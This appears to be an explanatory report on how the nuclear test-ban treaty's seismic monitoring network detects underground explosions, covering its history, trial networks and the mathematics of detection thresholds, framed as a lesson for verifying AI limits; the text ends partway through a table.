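# Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests: estimated capability, actual record and lessons for AI verification

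## The test-ban treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, after five decades in which states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. Its global monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), has stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. Before North Korea began testing in 2006, scientists had published estimates of the smallest explosion the network could detect. The network went on to detect all six North Korean tests, so its estimated capability can be compared with its actual record. This comparison is also useful for artificial intelligence, because the methods researchers now propose for verifying limits on AI have yet to face a real violation.

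### What the treaty bans and why it is not in force

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, bars each party from carrying out any nuclear explosion, whether or not its purpose is to test a weapon, and requires each party to prevent anyone else from carrying one out on territory it controls. The article sets no minimum size. According to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a December 2025 policy paper from the Arms Control Association, the main negotiating states understood the treaty to ban any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases, but to allow "subcritical" experiments, in which no such reaction starts.

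No network of distant sensors can verify a ban on nuclear tests all the way down to zero yield. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Academy of Sciences, 2002) lists tests with yields below 10 tons of TNT as likely to remain undetected, in a table reprinted by the Arms Control Association. Disputes over compliance have centred on tests this small. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it, and the United States never substantiated the charge. The Arms Control Association favours placing equipment at test sites to measure neutrons, which would show whether a chain reaction had taken place.

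The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states, all holders of nuclear technology, have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Elsewhere, support is close to universal. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the network, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. Slightly older documents give one fewer of each because Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026 (Dutch government's Treaty Database).

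Under general treaty law, signing a treaty is enough to oblige a state not to defeat its object and purpose. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test-ban treaty. North Korea has never signed the treaty, so it does not have even this obligation.

The monitoring network operates every day. Article IV requires it to be ready when the treaty enters into force, so in November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, now known as the CTBTO, to build it and run it provisionally.

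No state can yet demand an on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, a party will be able to request one, a 51-member Executive Council will act on the request, and a team will search the suspected site for evidence. Until then, the CTBTO can only practise. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes the third large exercise, with some 250 experts, after one in Kazakhstan in 2008 and one in Jordan in 2014. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Elena Chernenko of *Kommersant* that the organisers plant the evidence beforehand. Inspections under the treaty have therefore never been tested on a real explosion.

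### The stations and the data centre

When complete, the IMS will consist of 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries. Figures in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that construction is well advanced.

| Network | Stations planned | Certified at end of 2025 | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Ground motion, sent to Vienna continuously |
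| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Ground motion, sent to Vienna on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air too low for human hearing |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of the planned stations, xenon gas |

A certified station is one that meets the technical specification and counts as operational. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the successor to the 2002 study, counted three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011. Estimates from around 2000 thus concerned a network that was still largely planned. They had some basis in experience, however, because a prototype seismic network had been running since January 1995 and by 1998 had recorded French, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani tests.

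The host states own and operate the stations, so the network depends on governments that may one day be suspected of testing. The arrangement has so far survived considerable political strain. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, and Floyd told Chernenko that it has kept them running and sending data since it revoked its ratification. Hosts must also pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which the CTBTO reports has been hard for developing countries. Two such stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations only in 2025.

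All the data go to the International Data Centre (IDC), part of the CTBTO in Vienna. Its main seismic product is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, an analyst-checked list that gives each event's time, location with its uncertainty, magnitude and the stations that recorded it. Between 1995 and early 2000 a prototype centre near Washington did this work. According to the National Academy of Sciences, its bulletin appeared three to five days after the events and listed about 50 events a day on average, some 100,000 in five years. Signatory states can obtain the raw recordings as well as the bulletin, so a government that distrusts the IDC's analysis can do its own.

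### Why seismology carries the burden underground

Hydroacoustic stations cover the oceans well, and infrasound and radionuclide stations cover the atmosphere. The IMS has no sensors for explosions in space, and states depend on satellites to detect them. Seismology is the most effective technology for detecting underground tests. Radionuclide stations can also contribute a great deal there, but only if gas or particles escape the surrounding rock, which can trap them.

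A violator would also most likely test underground. The National Academy of Sciences judged this the best environment for a clandestine test and, for an experienced weapons state, the best for measuring how a weapon's parts perform. Every known nuclear test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has been underground.

Seismologists classify the waves from such an explosion by the distance at which they record them. Teleseismic waves arrive at stations more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Some travel along the surface, but body waves, which pass through the Earth's deep interior, matter more for monitoring. The fastest body waves are P-waves, which compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. Explosions generate P-waves efficiently, whereas earthquakes tend to put more of their energy into the slower, shearing S-waves. Between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres,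 teleseismic waves lose little strength, so stations outside a large country's borders can monitor its interior.

Regional waves stay within about the top 100 kilometres of the Earth. Out to about 1,200 kilometres they are usually larger than the teleseismic waves that reach distant stations, and for explosions below one kiloton they may be the only usable signal. They are harder to interpret because their shape depends on the local crust, which varies greatly between regions, so experience with regional waves in Nevada does not transfer directly to Korea.

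At the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, regional waves revealed small nuclear tests that teleseismic monitoring had missed. Western seismologists monitored underground tests there from 1961 to 1989, mostly with teleseismic signals, and documented the majority as they happened. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of regional recordings from Central Asia became available, and seismologists found 26 more nuclear explosions in them, most below a kiloton. This is one of the few direct checks on what a distant network misses, and finding the missed tests required recordings from stations closer to the site. The IMS provides some of that access because it has stations in countries that would never host an American one.

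Many primary stations are arrays, typically of 5 to 30 sensors spread over several square kilometres. Unlike background noise, a seismic wave crosses the sensors in a regular sequence, so adding the recordings together with delays that line up the wave brings out signals too weak for a single instrument to detect. The sequence also shows which direction the wave came from.

### From a signal to an accusation

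Monitoring an underground explosion involves five steps. In the first, detection, software picks out a signal from the background noise at a single station. The second, association, groups signals from different stations that seem to come from the same source, or "event". This is difficult when dozens of earthquakes a day produce overlapping signals. In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the draft list of events from which analysts start. The third step, location, uses differences in arrival times at the stations to estimate where and when the event happened, with a margin of error.

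These three steps are the IDC's work. The treaty reserves the remaining two for states.

Identification means deciding what the event was. The IDC screens out events that clearly look like earthquakes and gives technical advice when a state asks, but it does not declare that an event was a nuclear explosion. In the prototype years, about one or two events a year needed special study. They included two mine collapses in 1995, in the Urals and in Wyoming, a small earthquake in 1997 near Russia's Arctic test site, and the two underwater explosions that accompanied the loss of a Russian submarine in 2000. For these events, analysts also gathered recordings from stations outside the IMS. Published estimates of capability usually describe routine processing, which is less reliable than such special studies.

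Attribution, the last step, assigns a nuclear explosion to a country. For an underground test, a good location is normally enough because the shaft or tunnel is fixed in place. Location would not be enough for a bomb detonated on a ship in mid-ocean, or for a device that one country designed and tested on another's soil with permission.

The division of labour affects how to read the network's record. When the CTBTO reports that it detected an explosion, it vouches for having detected the signals, linked them to a single event and located that event. The National Research Council adds that the organisation does not assess whether an event might have been a deliberately muffled test, a judgement also left to governments.

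### Magnitude, yield and tamped explosions

Network estimates come in units of magnitude. Body-wave magnitude, written mb, follows from the P-wave:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here A is the amplitude of the ground motion at the station, T is the period of the wave, and C corrects for the distance the wave has travelled. The scale is logarithmic, so one full unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude, and 0.3 of a unit means a factor of two.

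Governments care more about yield, the energy that an explosion releases. The usual unit is the kiloton (kt), originally the energy of a thousand tons of TNT and now fixed at 4.2 trillion joules. A thousand tons of TNT would fill about forty lorries carrying 25 tons each. The Academy's threshold, below which tests are likely to escape notice, is 10 tons, or less than half a lorry load.

To estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, analysts need to know how well it transferred energy to the surrounding rock. In a tamped explosion, the device has little or no space around it, so the rock receives the full shock. A tamped one-kiloton explosion registers very roughly at magnitude 4, though this varies considerably between sites. The same device fired in the middle of a large cavity would produce a much smaller signal. Seismologists call this evasion method cavity decoupling. A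 claim that the network can detect "one kiloton" is therefore incomplete without details of how the tester fired the device.

### National technical means

Before the IMS existed, states monitored one another with their own seismic stations, air-sampling aircraft, satellites and communications intercepts. Arms-control treaties call these national technical means. The United States detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by routine air sampling over the Pacific, and the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space relied on such means alone. By the mid-1990s most governments no longer wanted to depend on what a few nuclear powers chose to tell them, and they built the CTBT around a shared system. The treaty still allows each party to use its own means if it respects international law, and forbids others to interfere with them.

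In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center monitors for nuclear tests. The National Research Council found American capability superior to that of the CTBTO, partly because the United States can concentrate on countries of concern while the IMS must cover the whole world more or less equally. But much of the American capability is secret, which limits its use in persuading others. American intelligence also missed apparent South African preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert in 1977, until the Soviet Union alerted Washington.

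The thousands of seismometers that universities and public agencies run to study earthquakes are a third source of data. A state planning a secret test would have to take all three into account, so published estimates for the IMS understate the risk of discovery, by an amount that outsiders cannot check.

### What experts claimed in advance

The 2002 study, as the National Research Council summarised it ten years later, projected that a completed IMS would detect and identify with high confidence any explosion of at least one kiloton, in any environment, if the tester did not try to hide it. The network would also detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons, but confirming that an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection. Under water, it would detect explosions as small as one ton. The study found only two plausible evasion methods, cavity decoupling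 and masking a test among a mine's large chemical blasts. Both were judged difficult, with a significant chance of detection at all but very low yields.

The evidence for these claims was stronger for unconcealed tests than for concealed ones. The claims about unconcealed tests drew on decades of recorded explosions and five years of prototype bulletins, and the National Academy of Sciences noted considerable agreement about them among experts. The argument over evasion was about whether a scheme was practical, given how many ways it could go wrong, and whether it would teach a weapons designer anything worth the risk.

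States have conducted ten nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, six of them in North Korea. All ten were underground, and the governments concerned announced them. Yet officials draw broad conclusions from this record. In April 2026 Floyd said that the network could detect even a relatively small weapons test anywhere in the world, and that if a state tested, "it will be known to all", as WTOP News reported in *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Whether ten announced explosions can support this assurance depends on what experts had claimed beforehand, what evidence they had, and which of their claims the explosions tested.

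## How the network was rehearsed before the treaty

The estimates published in 2002 were based on trial runs of an international network, the first in 1984, and on recordings of real nuclear explosions. Experts had almost no such evidence when governments first asked what seismometers could detect. In April 1958 an American government committee reported that 24 stations inside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The world's first fully contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada, had taken place only seven months earlier, and even the distance its seismic waves had reached was in dispute. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced a maximum of 400 kilometres, then raised it to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested, based on a recording made in Alaska. The new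 figure was also doubtful, because that recording showed many other signals of similar size within 24 hours.

In July 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to study how to verify a test ban. The British proposed 160 to 170 stations on land, each with about ten seismometers. This network was supposed to identify 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, some 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. As Corden notes in a 2013 article on the treaty, further research showed that monitoring underground tests was harder than the experts had expected, and in 1959 cavity decoupling became another worry. But comparison with later networks suggests that the 170 stations would have covered the whole world down to about magnitude 3. Governments never built them, so no one could test either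 the optimistic or the pessimistic forecasts.

### A standing group of scientists

For the next fifteen years, scientists met occasionally in Geneva. After the July 1973 meeting, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never produce a concrete result. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. In July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference agreed and set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, which worked for the next two decades. Its early members came from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, and from countries outside both blocs, such as India, Egypt and Sweden.

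The Group had to specify a monitoring system made up of a global network of stations, communication links, and centres to process the data. It divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II was mainly the recorded waveforms, which took up far more space. Stations would send Level II data only for events of particular interest. In the first small trials, in 1978, analysts read the measurements off seismograms by eye and sent them by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's network.

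Because of this division, a data centre that received only Level I measurements could not examine the signal itself and had to rely on the station analyst's judgment.

### The tests of 1984 and 1991

In March 1984 the Group presented a design to the Geneva body, by then called the Conference on Disarmament. It called for more than 50 existing or planned stations, data exchange over the weather network, and new international data centres. The first large trial, the Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test (GSETT-1), followed that autumn. North and Basham (1985), in *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)*, give its dates as 15 October to 15 December. The participants exchanged Level I data, mostly over the weather network. The trial gave them practice in running an international exchange, but the data centres still did not receive the waveforms.

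The second trial, GSETT-2, added waveforms. The Group agreed on it in 1987 and prepared for it in stages. A communications experiment in October and November 1990 helped resolve practical problems, and 24 countries then ran the system for a week, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament. The main phase lasted from 22 April to 9 June 1991. *Regional detection performance during GSETT-2* (Ringdal, 1991) reports that 34 countries took part and that 60 stations supplied data for 42 consecutive days. National centres first processed the recordings, then sent their results and segments of waveform to four experimental international centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington. The trial's archive at IRIS, an American seismological consortium, holds measurements from 3,000 events.

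A week into the trial, an earthquake of surface-wave magnitude 7.3 struck the western Caucasus. One catalogue lists 114 aftershocks on the same day. Ringdal (1992), in *GSETT-2 Evaluation*, reports that the aftershocks put a considerable load on the national and international centres, and that the Group selected this day for reprocessing. This unplanned stress test was relevant to a test ban because the signals of a small explosion could easily disappear among so many others.

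In 1991, the participants together exchanged about three megabytes of data a day. The present system handles about 36 gigabytes a day, more than ten thousand times as much.

### GSETT-3 and the prototype data centre

The third trial, GSETT-3, ran continuously and used one international centre instead of four. It began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the treaty. The August 1994 plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. By the summer of 1996, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations had taken part, and 60 countries had contributed in some form. Ringdal (1996) acknowledges in *Monitoring a CTBT* that recruiting participants was harder and took much longer than expected. In August 1996 the trial included only 32 of the 50 primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations in the treaty's planned monitoring network, the IMS.

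The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d’experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), the Group's own account of the first year and a half, openly describes what went wrong.

| Task | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Running the data centre | A disk failure stopped work for seven days in May 1995 | New disks, and a call for more backup equipment |
| Finding events by computer | Analysts had to add 30 percent of the events in the 1995 bulletin | New software in 1996, which cut the share to 15 percent |
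| Locating events | For about 65 percent of events above magnitude 4, the area of uncertainty exceeded 1,000 square kilometres | A plan to calibrate the network region by region |
| Estimating depth | The software or an analyst set an arbitrary depth for 70 percent of events | The Group called for better methods |
| Delivering data | Only France and Japan kept availability above 99 percent for long periods | The Group called for sturdier stations, spare parts and quicker repairs |

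Of these problems, the location errors mattered most directly for the treaty. An on-site inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors would not know where to search if the uncertainty were larger. The data centre's uncertainty estimates were also unreliable. For each event it drew an ellipse that should have contained the true location with 90 percent probability, but comparisons with national networks showed that the event sometimes lay outside it. The Group blamed uneven coverage and a lack of calibration, which corrects for the speed of seismic waves through the rock around each station. Small calibration trials markedly improved the locations.

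On average, the data centre's body-wave magnitudes were 0.21 to 0.25 units lower than those in the American earthquake bulletin. A network that records a magnitude 4.0 earthquake as 3.75 will appear to detect smaller events than it does. The Group pointed out this bias itself and used the American magnitudes when it plotted the thresholds it had observed.

The evaluators compared the network's bulletin with those of other earthquake networks to find out which events it had missed. They then adjusted a computer simulation to match the observed performance and used it to estimate performance in the rest of the world. For March 1996, the simulation gave a 90 percent detection threshold of about magnitude 3.6 or lower in north-western Europe, North America, Central Asia and Australia, and of 4.2 to 4.6 over most of the southern oceans. Ringdal, who had been the Group's first scientific secretary,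 concluded that the trial had confirmed the theoretical estimates for well-covered areas, and that this gave confidence in the estimates for other areas.

The first half of that conclusion has good support. The second half is an extrapolation, and it is weakest where earthquakes are rare, as in most of Russia, because a network's performance can be tested only on events that happen. Around North Korea, the trial network was already fairly strong. It included arrays at Wonju in South Korea and Matsushiro in Japan and a station at Hailar in north-eastern China, but not yet the planned Russian station at Ussuriysk, near the North Korean border.

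After the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, the experimental data centre became the Prototype International Data Centre. It tested the procedures that the data centre in Vienna took over in February 2000. Its bulletin of about 100,000 events was a large sample for checking detection and location, though almost all of the events were earthquakes or mining blasts. According to the National Academy of Sciences, 40 percent or more of each day's detections were left out of the bulletin because they could not be assigned to an event, typically because too few stations had recorded the source. Signals from a very small nuclear test could be among these unassigned detections.

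The prototype published its bulletin openly, so outside scientists could examine its work. When operations moved to Vienna, the CTBTO restricted the bulletin to national data centres. The Academy objected, arguing that a wider community of users would greatly improve the quality of the centre's work.

### What the Semipalatinsk archive revealed

Only explosions can show how well a network detects explosions, though earthquakes can show how sensitive it is. The largest archive available for this came from Semipalatinsk, where 340 underground nuclear tests are now known to have taken place. That total probably includes 26 tests found only in regional recordings, which would mean that distant monitoring had missed about one test in thirteen.

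This miss rate does not apply directly to the IMS. Western monitors in the Soviet period relied mainly on teleseismic waves, whereas the designers of the IMS spaced its stations closely enough to use regional waves as well. Most of the missed tests were also unusually small, at less than a kiloton. Western monitors did much better with larger explosions, and documents that Russia later released supported their results.

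The archive also helped improve the network. Ringdal (2000) describes a calibration programme, planned in January 1999, that asked states for the exact place, depth and time of past nuclear explosions and large chemical blasts. With these, seismologists can measure how far a calculated location is from the true one and correct for the difference. They also use the archive to relate magnitude to yield and to learn what explosions look like on a seismogram, as later sections discuss.

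### The explosions of 1995 to 1998

France and China were still testing when GSETT-3 began, so the trial network could record nuclear explosions as they happened. The Academy reports that many stations recorded these tests and that analysts characterised them promptly. China's last test took place on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

The prototype had another trial in May 1998, when more than 60 stations detected India's test of 11 May, more than 60 detected Pakistan's test of 28 May, and more than 50 detected Pakistan's second, smaller test two days later. Locating an event normally requires only three stations, so these explosions were well above the smallest the network could detect. They confirmed that it worked for tests of this size but gave little information about its threshold.

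India also announced that it had conducted two tests below one kiloton at 06:51 Greenwich Mean Time on 13 May 1998, but the network detected no signal from them. Seismologists checked the regional stations that had strongly recorded the 11 May explosion, including one where its signal was more than a thousand times the noise. Because they found nothing, they could calculate that any signal on 13 May was at least 500 times smaller than the one on 11 May, a difference of about 2.7 magnitude units.

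Either the explosions were extremely small or they did not take place as announced. Seismic data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the case is neither a clear miss nor a clear success. The Academy saw no indication that India had tried to hide a test, and a government that announces one has little reason to. Analysts also knew from India's announcement when and roughly where to look, an advantage they would not have with a state testing in secret.

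Such ceilings can be set without a tip-off. By 1996 the Group had developed an experimental method, called threshold monitoring, that continuously estimates the largest event that could have occurred at a given place without the network detecting it, but the data centre was not yet using it in daily operation.

### Rehearsals without an opponent

As far as is known, none of the states whose explosions are in this record were trying to hide them from seismometers. The 100,000 ordinary events and the open tests of 1995 to 1998 could not show how often the network would miss an explosion muffled in a cavity.

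The trials also depended on cooperation, whereas a state that wanted to cheat might tamper with its stations or their data. The Group proposed digital signatures that would reveal any changes to the data. By 1996 engineers had tested the method successfully on one sensor, but it was not yet in general use. The most common causes of lost data during the trial were power cuts, lightning and broken equipment. Operators got plenty of practice with these accidental outages, but a cheating state could time an outage to hide a nuclear test.

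The US National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) described the capability of the unfinished International Monitoring System as a projection that would take several years to validate. Some estimates put its high-confidence threshold at about one kiloton worldwide for unconcealed tests, but this was never a formal design requirement. The US government also wanted to be able to monitor explosions of a few kilotons in selected areas even if the tester tried to evade detection.

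The Council calculated that monitors would have to detect and identify events down to about magnitude 2.5 in the areas of concern to catch a fully muffled one-kiloton explosion. It projected a threshold of about 4.0 for the IMS worldwide and about 3.5 in Eurasia, so even in Eurasia the signal could be ten times too weak for the network. The Council thought additional stations, possibly including mobile ones, might make up the difference.

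## How a seismic detection threshold is calculated

Seismologists calculate a detection threshold, such as the magnitude 4.0 in the American projection of 1997, starting from the background noise at each station. The threshold is the magnitude at which an event has a 90 percent chance of detection at three or more stations, the number normally needed to locate it. For a small network, the calculation can be done by hand. The method is almost the same for earthquakes as for explosions, so seismologists can use earthquakes to check the results instead of waiting for a nuclear test.

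### What one station can detect

Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly move the ground, and software can detect a P-wave only if it stands out from this noise. Noise levels differ greatly between stations. In January 2013, the noise at an exposed station in the Cook Islands had about 18 times the amplitude of the noise at a quiet station in Germany.

To compare noise with events, seismologists express it as a magnitude. They use the ordinary magnitude formula but put in the amplitude of the noise, N, where the amplitude of the signal would go:

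a = log₁₀(N/T) + C

The result, a, is the "noise magnitude", the size of an event whose P-wave would be exactly as strong as the noise. As before, T is the period of the wave and C is the correction for distance, so each station's noise magnitude depends on where the event occurs.

A signal that only equals the noise does not count as a detection. The software requires a minimum signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the map that the National Academy of Sciences published in 2002 assumed a ratio of 3.2. The station's threshold, μ, is therefore somewhat higher than its noise magnitude:

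μ = a + log₁₀(SNR)

Requiring a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.2 raises the station's detection threshold by about half a magnitude unit, because the logarithm of 3.2 is about 0.5. A lower ratio would let the station detect smaller events, but more random fluctuations would also be counted as signals.

For example, suppose the noise at a station has an amplitude of half a nanometre at a period of one second, and C is 3.5 for the place of interest. The noise magnitude is then 3.2 and the threshold is 3.7. If the noise doubles, the threshold rises by 0.3. An array can lower the threshold, because adding up the recordings of n sensors ideally reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With 25 sensors, the noise falls to a fifth and the threshold drops by 0.7.

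The threshold of a single station is only an average. Rock focuses seismic waves along some paths and weakens them along others, so two stations at the same distance can record quite different amplitudes. When 74 stations measured North Korea's 2017 test, their magnitudes had a standard deviation of 0.35, as Kværna (2019), in *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability*, reported. That corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in amplitude. The calculation treats this scatter as a bell curve and gives the probability that a station detects an event of magnitude m as:

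P(m) = Φ((m − μ)/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The station has a 50 percent chance of detecting an event at its threshold magnitude of 3.7. For a 90 percent chance, the event must be 1.28 standard deviations larger, which is magnitude 4.15 when σ is 0.35.

### Ten stations and three detections

Now take ten such stations, all with the same noise and all equally far from the event. Each detects it with probability p, independently of the others. The network fails if no station detects the event, or only one, or only two. Subtracting these three cases from certainty gives the probability of at least three detections:

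P(at least 3 of 10) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

The factors 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways to choose one station and two stations out of ten. With p = 0.45, the probability that no station detects the event is 0.3 percent, that exactly one does is 2.1 percent, and that exactly two do is 7.6 percent. These add up to 10 percent, so the probability that at least three stations detect the event is 90 percent, even though each station is more likely to miss it than detect it.

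In the example, a station has a 45 percent chance of detecting an event of about magnitude 3.66, which is therefore the network's threshold. A single station needs an event of magnitude 4.15 to be as reliable as the network. The network's threshold is about half a magnitude unit lower, even though the network has to meet a stricter requirement.

| Size of event relative to the network threshold | Chance at one station | Chance at three or more of ten |
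|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units smaller | 6 percent | 2 percent |
| 0.3 units smaller (half the amplitude) | 16 percent | 21 percent |
| At the threshold | 45 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.3 units larger (twice the amplitude) | 77 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

An event somewhat below the threshold may still be detected, but the chance falls quickly as the event gets smaller. A state planning a secret test would want to stay well below the published threshold, since a test at half the threshold amplitude would still have a one-in-five chance of being detected.

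Real stations are far from identical. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, ranked them by noise level in *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009). The best primary station for distant events, an array in central Australia, could detect events almost two magnitude units smaller than the worst could. A computer must therefore add up the probabilities of every possible combination of stations. It repeats this for a grid of points covering the globe and draws contours through the results.

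NORSAR's *Seismic Threshold Monitoring for continuous assessment of Global detection capability* (1998) describes a shortcut that calculates the magnitude at which each station would detect an event with 90 percent probability, ranks the stations, and takes the third-lowest value as the network's threshold. In the cases NORSAR examined, the result differed from the full calculation by 0 to 0.2 magnitude units, less than the uncertainty of either method. When many stations are equally good, the shortcut gives a higher, more conservative threshold. For the ten identical stations, it would give 4.15 instead of 3.66.

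### When stations fail together

The network formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual stations. This is correct only if the stations succeed or fail independently of one another, but some disturbances affect many stations at once.

Suppose the ten stations share good conditions half the time and bad conditions the other half. Each station detects 80 percent of events of a certain size in good conditions and only 10 percent in bad ones, for an average of 45 percent. But the network detects nearly every event in good conditions and just 7 percent in bad ones. Its average is about 54 percent, below the 90 percent that the formula gives for independent stations.

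A large earthquake creates bad conditions of this kind because its waves spread around the world and keep the ground moving for many minutes after the first arrival, in a slowly fading tail called the coda. If the coda doubled the noise at all ten stations, the chance of detecting a magnitude 3.66 event would fall from 90 to 21 percent. With ten times the noise, the chance would be less than one in a million.

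In NORSAR's *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002), Kværna used IMS data to measure how much a large earthquake raises the detection threshold. The earthquake, of surface-wave magnitude 7.6, struck near the coast of Peru on 7 July 2001. Kværna calculated the network's threshold over five minutes, starting 80 seconds after the earthquake began. It had risen by more than one magnitude unit across South America and the surrounding area, and by 1.9 near the epicentre. In another large earthquake, which NORSAR had analysed in 1998, thresholds were higher worldwide after 12 minutes and back to normal after about 30.

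A nuclear explosion can have the same effect on a smaller scale. When India tested on 11 May 1998, the signals temporarily reduced the network's sensitivity everywhere, most of all near the test site. A second, smaller explosion a few minutes later would have been harder to detect.

Communication failures can also cut off several stations at once, and a fault at the data centre can affect them all, as a seven-day disk failure did in 1995. Traditional threshold maps leave out such faults and the coda of large earthquakes because they use statistical models of noise under ordinary conditions. A 90 percent threshold on such a map therefore applies only under those conditions. A state might find a gap in detection of several minutes after a large earthquake, but it would need to have a test ready without knowing when the earthquake would happen.

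### Threshold monitoring

Frode Ringdal and Tormod Kværna of NORSAR developed threshold monitoring to deal with these changes. Their method uses the ground motion that the stations record, rather than assumed noise, to set a moment-by-moment upper limit on the size of any unnoticed event at a chosen place.

The computer first works out when the P-wave from an event at that place would have reached each station. It then measures how strongly the ground was moving there at that time and converts the measurement into a magnitude, aᵢ(t), for station i. If an event did occur, this is roughly its magnitude. If none occurred, an event much larger than aᵢ(t) can be ruled out, because its waves would have moved the ground more. The results from all the stations go into one formula:

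g(m, t) = 1 − ∏ᵢ [1 − Φ((m − aᵢ(t))/σᵢ)]

The symbol ∏ means the terms for all stations are multiplied together. g is the probability that an event of magnitude m at time t would have produced a signal stronger than the recorded motion at one or more stations. The upper limit is the magnitude at which g equals 0.90. When a small local earthquake disturbs one station, the limit hardly rises, because the quiet stations still rule out a large event.

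For the ten identical stations, the upper limit in quiet conditions is about magnitude 2.9, three-quarters of a unit below the detection threshold of 3.66. NORSAR found a typical difference of 0.5 to 1 unit in real data. The limit is lower because it depends on one station instead of three and does not require a signal to exceed the noise by any margin. An analyst could say only that any larger event would probably have left a trace, not that the network would detect a magnitude 2.9 event.

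Ringdal and Kværna (1992), in *Continuous Seismic Threshold Monitoring*, tried the method for a week in October 1990 on the Soviet test site at Novaya Zemlya, using two arrays in Norway and one in Finland. For more than 99 percent of the week, the upper limit was below magnitude 2.5. It rose above that level in 34 short peaks totaling 43 minutes. Each peak matched an event that a seismic network had located independently. One was the Soviet nuclear test of 24 October, for which the method gave a peak of 5.64 against a measured magnitude of 5.7.

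In the trial, a larger event could have gone unnoticed at so few moments that analysts could examine each one. But the method depended on corrections calculated from earlier explosions at the same site, which were all large. Small explosions produce a different mix of frequencies, and Ringdal and Kværna were uncertain how much this would affect the result.

On 5 December 1997 an earthquake of surface-wave magnitude 7.7 struck near Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, and at least 200 detectable aftershocks followed within 12 hours. The individual arrays monitoring Novaya Zemlya recorded many of them, but the network's combined limit hardly changed because the arrays were using high frequencies, at which the signals of distant earthquakes are weaker and fade sooner. NORSAR cautions that the method would not have worked as well if the earthquakes had been close to the test site.

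Threshold monitoring now runs routinely at the IDC. According to Kværna, it uses real data, which reflect outages and earthquakes, to map the average and worst three-station threshold in each hour. In 2019 he argued that the CTBTO was not using the method's full potential, and proposed the maps as a regular measure of the network's performance. They would be more informative than the number of certified stations because they would show what the network could detect at a given time.

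### The published estimates

In 1984, before the IMS existed, the seismologist Hans-Peter Harjes calculated what 50 stations around the world could detect with teleseismic waves. His thresholds were magnitude 4.0 to 4.5 for the northern part of the globe and 4.5 to 4.9 for the southern hemisphere. Later estimates, which include regional waves, are considerably lower. The National Academy of Sciences wrote in 2002 that it was only then becoming clear how much these waves improved detection.

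The Academy's own map showed the expected performance of the completed primary network, based on noise measurements and experience with running stations. Ten years later the National Research Council published a map that Kværna and Ringdal had prepared for the network of late 2007, when 38 stations were sending data. Kværna and Ringdal made a new calculation in 2013. Separately, Gaebler and Ceranna of Germany's geological survey combined the noise at IMS stations in 2013 with a computer model of how waves weaken with distance (*Detection capability of the IMS seismic network based on ambient seismic noise measurements*, 2016).

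| Estimate | Primary stations assumed | Magnitude detected with three or more stations |
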